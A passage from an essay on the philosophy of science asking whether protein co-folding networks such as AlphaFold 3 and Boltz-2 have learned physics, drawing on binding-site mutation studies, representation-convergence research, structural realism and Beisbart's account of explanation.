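AlphaFold 3 and several similar networks predict how a protein and a smaller molecule fit together, which biologists call co-folding. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 places the small molecule correctly in about 93% of cases when given the binding site. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) compares this with about 60% for AutoDock Vina, a physics-based program. If success showed that a network had learned the relevant forces, AlphaFold 3 should encode more about them than AutoDock Vina does.

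To find out, they altered binding sites until the molecule should no longer fit or stick. They began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids help to hold it in place. The researchers changed all the amino acids in contact with ATP in three ways:

- They replaced them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly everything that holds ATP.
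- They replaced them with phenylalanine, whose bulky ring should fill the site and leave no room for ATP.
- They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size or chemical properties.

All four networks in the study (AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) still placed ATP in much the same position after the glycine change. After the phenylalanine change, some predictions shifted, but RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 kept ATP entirely inside the site. Several of the predictions for altered sites contained overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

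The training data included CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1 with a drug-like molecule, a combination not in that data. Three of the four networks again left the molecule almost where it had been. The researchers also tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–molecule pairs with altered sites. In more than half of the cases that AlphaFold 3 had originally predicted correctly, the molecule stayed in the same place. Even among high-confidence predictions, it did so in 42% to 52% of cases, depending on how the site was altered.

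The researchers judged these predictions by physical principles and didn't make the altered proteins. With glycine, a cavity remains, and ATP might still bind there weakly. The networks must also place the molecule somewhere, even if it would really drift away. The phenylalanine result is harder to defend, because the molecule and the rings can't occupy the same space. The networks did respond when the researchers modified a sugar so that it could form fewer bonds with its protein. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the site after the first modification, and AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually. The networks seem to have learned something about what makes molecules bind, but familiarity with a protein can override it.

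Newer networks show the same mixture. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) examined Boltz-2, released in 2025. Networks like this start from random positions and gradually turn them into a shape, so repeated runs produce different shapes. If the network had learned the physics, each shape should appear about as often as it does in nature. For example, if it produces one shape in 90% of runs and another in 10%, the natural logarithm of 90/10 is about 2.2, which at room temperature corresponds to an energy difference of about 1.3 kilocalories per mole. Scientists can compare this with the real difference.

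Finding rare shapes by chance would take too many runs, so Hasyim repeatedly changed part of the random input, steered the search towards unusual shapes, and corrected the counts for the steering. Boltz-2 produced physically reasonable changes of shape. For the bacterial protein EF-Tu, for example, it produced compact, half-open and open forms, and the half-open form was unlike anything in the training data. But it produced shapes close to those in its training data too often. Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 has both learned some physics and memorised shapes.

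A lack of overlapping atoms is no longer good evidence of learned physics in these networks. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) explains that the Boltz networks offer a feature that applies simple physical formulas while the shape is forming, including one that pushes atoms apart. People wrote those formulas, so their effects don't come from training.

### When networks agree

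The no-miracles argument would be stronger if networks with different designs and training data developed the same internal structure. In 2024 Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks' representations become more alike as the networks get larger and predict better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the no-miracles argument could explain this convergence, because all the networks would be approaching the true structure of whatever produced their data.

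Huh and colleagues compared image networks with language models using pictures and their captions. For each picture, we can list the ten others that the image network represents most similarly, then do the same for its caption in the language model. If the two lists have three items in common, the score is 0.3. With 1,000 pictures, unrelated networks would score about 0.01, so even a low score can be well above chance. Better language models agreed more with the image networks, although the agreement was far from complete.

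In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue that common measures of similarity between networks' representations give larger networks higher scores even when the representations are unrelated. After they corrected for this, most of the similarity in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but networks still tended to have the same items as close neighbours.

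Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), using dozens of networks for molecules, materials and proteins. Some received formulas written as text and others received the positions of atoms. Their representations were often very similar, and networks that predict the forces between atoms became more alike as they became more accurate. But for structures very unlike those in training, nearly all the networks produced similar representations that carried little information, so similarity between networks can evidently result from a shared limitation.

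The altered binding sites are an even clearer example. Four networks placed ATP in the same position in a site that could hardly hold it, and the obvious reason is that all four had learned from the same known structure. Protein networks generally learn from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured shapes, and many have similar designs. Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks had likewise agreed partly because they had learned the same labels. To test whether agreement comes from reality or from shared data, researchers could train networks of different designs on protein families that don't overlap, then alter the proteins and see whether the networks agree on the physically correct change. Agreement on ordinary proteins can't show which it is, because a network that had learned the right forces and one that had memorised known structures would both get them right.

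### Relations, instruments and false theories

The best-known objection to the original no-miracles argument is that false theories have also succeeded. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin-Jean Fresnel explained light as vibrations in an invisible substance, the ether, and derived equations for how much light a surface reflects. The equations correctly show that ordinary glass reflects 4% of the light that strikes it head-on. Physicists later concluded that there is no ether. If many successful theories have turned out to be wrong about what exists, we should expect the same of successful networks.

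John Worrall replied that science keeps the relations a theory describes even when it gives up the theory's entities, a view known as structural realism. Fresnel's equations, for example, survive in the modern theory of electromagnetic fields, which also gives 4%. On this view, a successful network might capture real relations without representing real entities. This fits networks well, since the messages in Cranmer's graph network could be any linear transformation of the forces, so only their relations to one another were fixed. Comparisons between networks also measure relations, such as which molecules lie close together. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, points out that if networks discover real patterns, we should expect networks of different designs to converge.

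A structural realist still has to say which relations a network captures. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that it is almost empty to claim only that some relations with a certain structure exist, because any large enough collection of things can be arranged to fit that structure. For AlphaFold, the relevant relations are between shapes and energies, and between changes in a protein and changes in its behaviour. AlphaFold 2's score matches energy well when comparing good shapes with bad ones, but not when comparing two shapes that the protein really takes. The altered binding sites show that AlphaFold 3 is often wrong about how changing a protein changes its behaviour.

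Instrumentalists treat a theory as a tool for prediction and see no need to believe that its inner structure matches anything in the world. Van Fraassen argued that the success of science is no miracle because scientists discard theories that fail. Training does the same to networks even more directly, by changing weights that predict badly. This explains why the networks we have are good at the cases used to select them, but not why one of them also succeeds on a quite different kind of case. AlphaFold has some such successes, such as recognising good shapes without related sequences, but its failures on altered proteins are what an instrumentalist would expect. Culcu found no structural realism in five papers about machine learning and classified three as treating structure as something people construct, but five papers classified by one person are weak evidence about the field.

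Realists can also reply to the history of false theories by believing only in the parts of a theory that produced its success. They argue that Fresnel's successful predictions came from his equations and did not require the ether. Historians have to identify these parts in hindsight, and critics can accuse them of crediting whatever survived. With a network, researchers can remove a part and measure what it contributed, or retrain the network without certain data, as in the CFold test. The no-miracles argument is therefore more useful for networks as a guide to experiments than as a proof. Success is a reason to look for real structure, and experiments can show whether that structure is responsible for the success.

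### Whether a biologist gains an explanation

Even if AlphaFold has learned an energy function, a biologist who uses it may not be able to explain anything. Beisbart reconstructs a network's prediction as an argument. For AlphaFold, the first premise gives the sequences of the protein and its relatives. The second is that proteins' shapes depend on such sequences in the way AlphaFold calculates. The predicted shape follows, but the second premise only restates what the network does. A law or mechanism might be hidden in it, but the biologist can't tell.

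Beisbart requires more for understanding why something is so. The person must have a correct explanation, accept it with good reason, and be able to use it to draw conclusions about similar cases. A biologist who only trusts AlphaFold is like someone who trusts that a friend knows where the party is but doesn't know herself. The solar-system network did better because its designers had built in much of Newton's mechanics. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". He also doubts that using the network to answer further questions is enough for understanding, because the person can't draw the conclusions without the computer.

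He allows that networks can help scientists find explanations in another way. A scientist can run a network many times, change one input and see whether the output changes, as in an experiment. Researchers have used a different kind of machine-learning model in this way to support the claim that human activity contributes to global warming. But the method works only if the model correctly predicts the effects of the change. A biologist who replaced the amino acids around ATP in CDK2 and saw AlphaFold 3 leave the ATP in place would wrongly conclude that those amino acids had not been holding it there.
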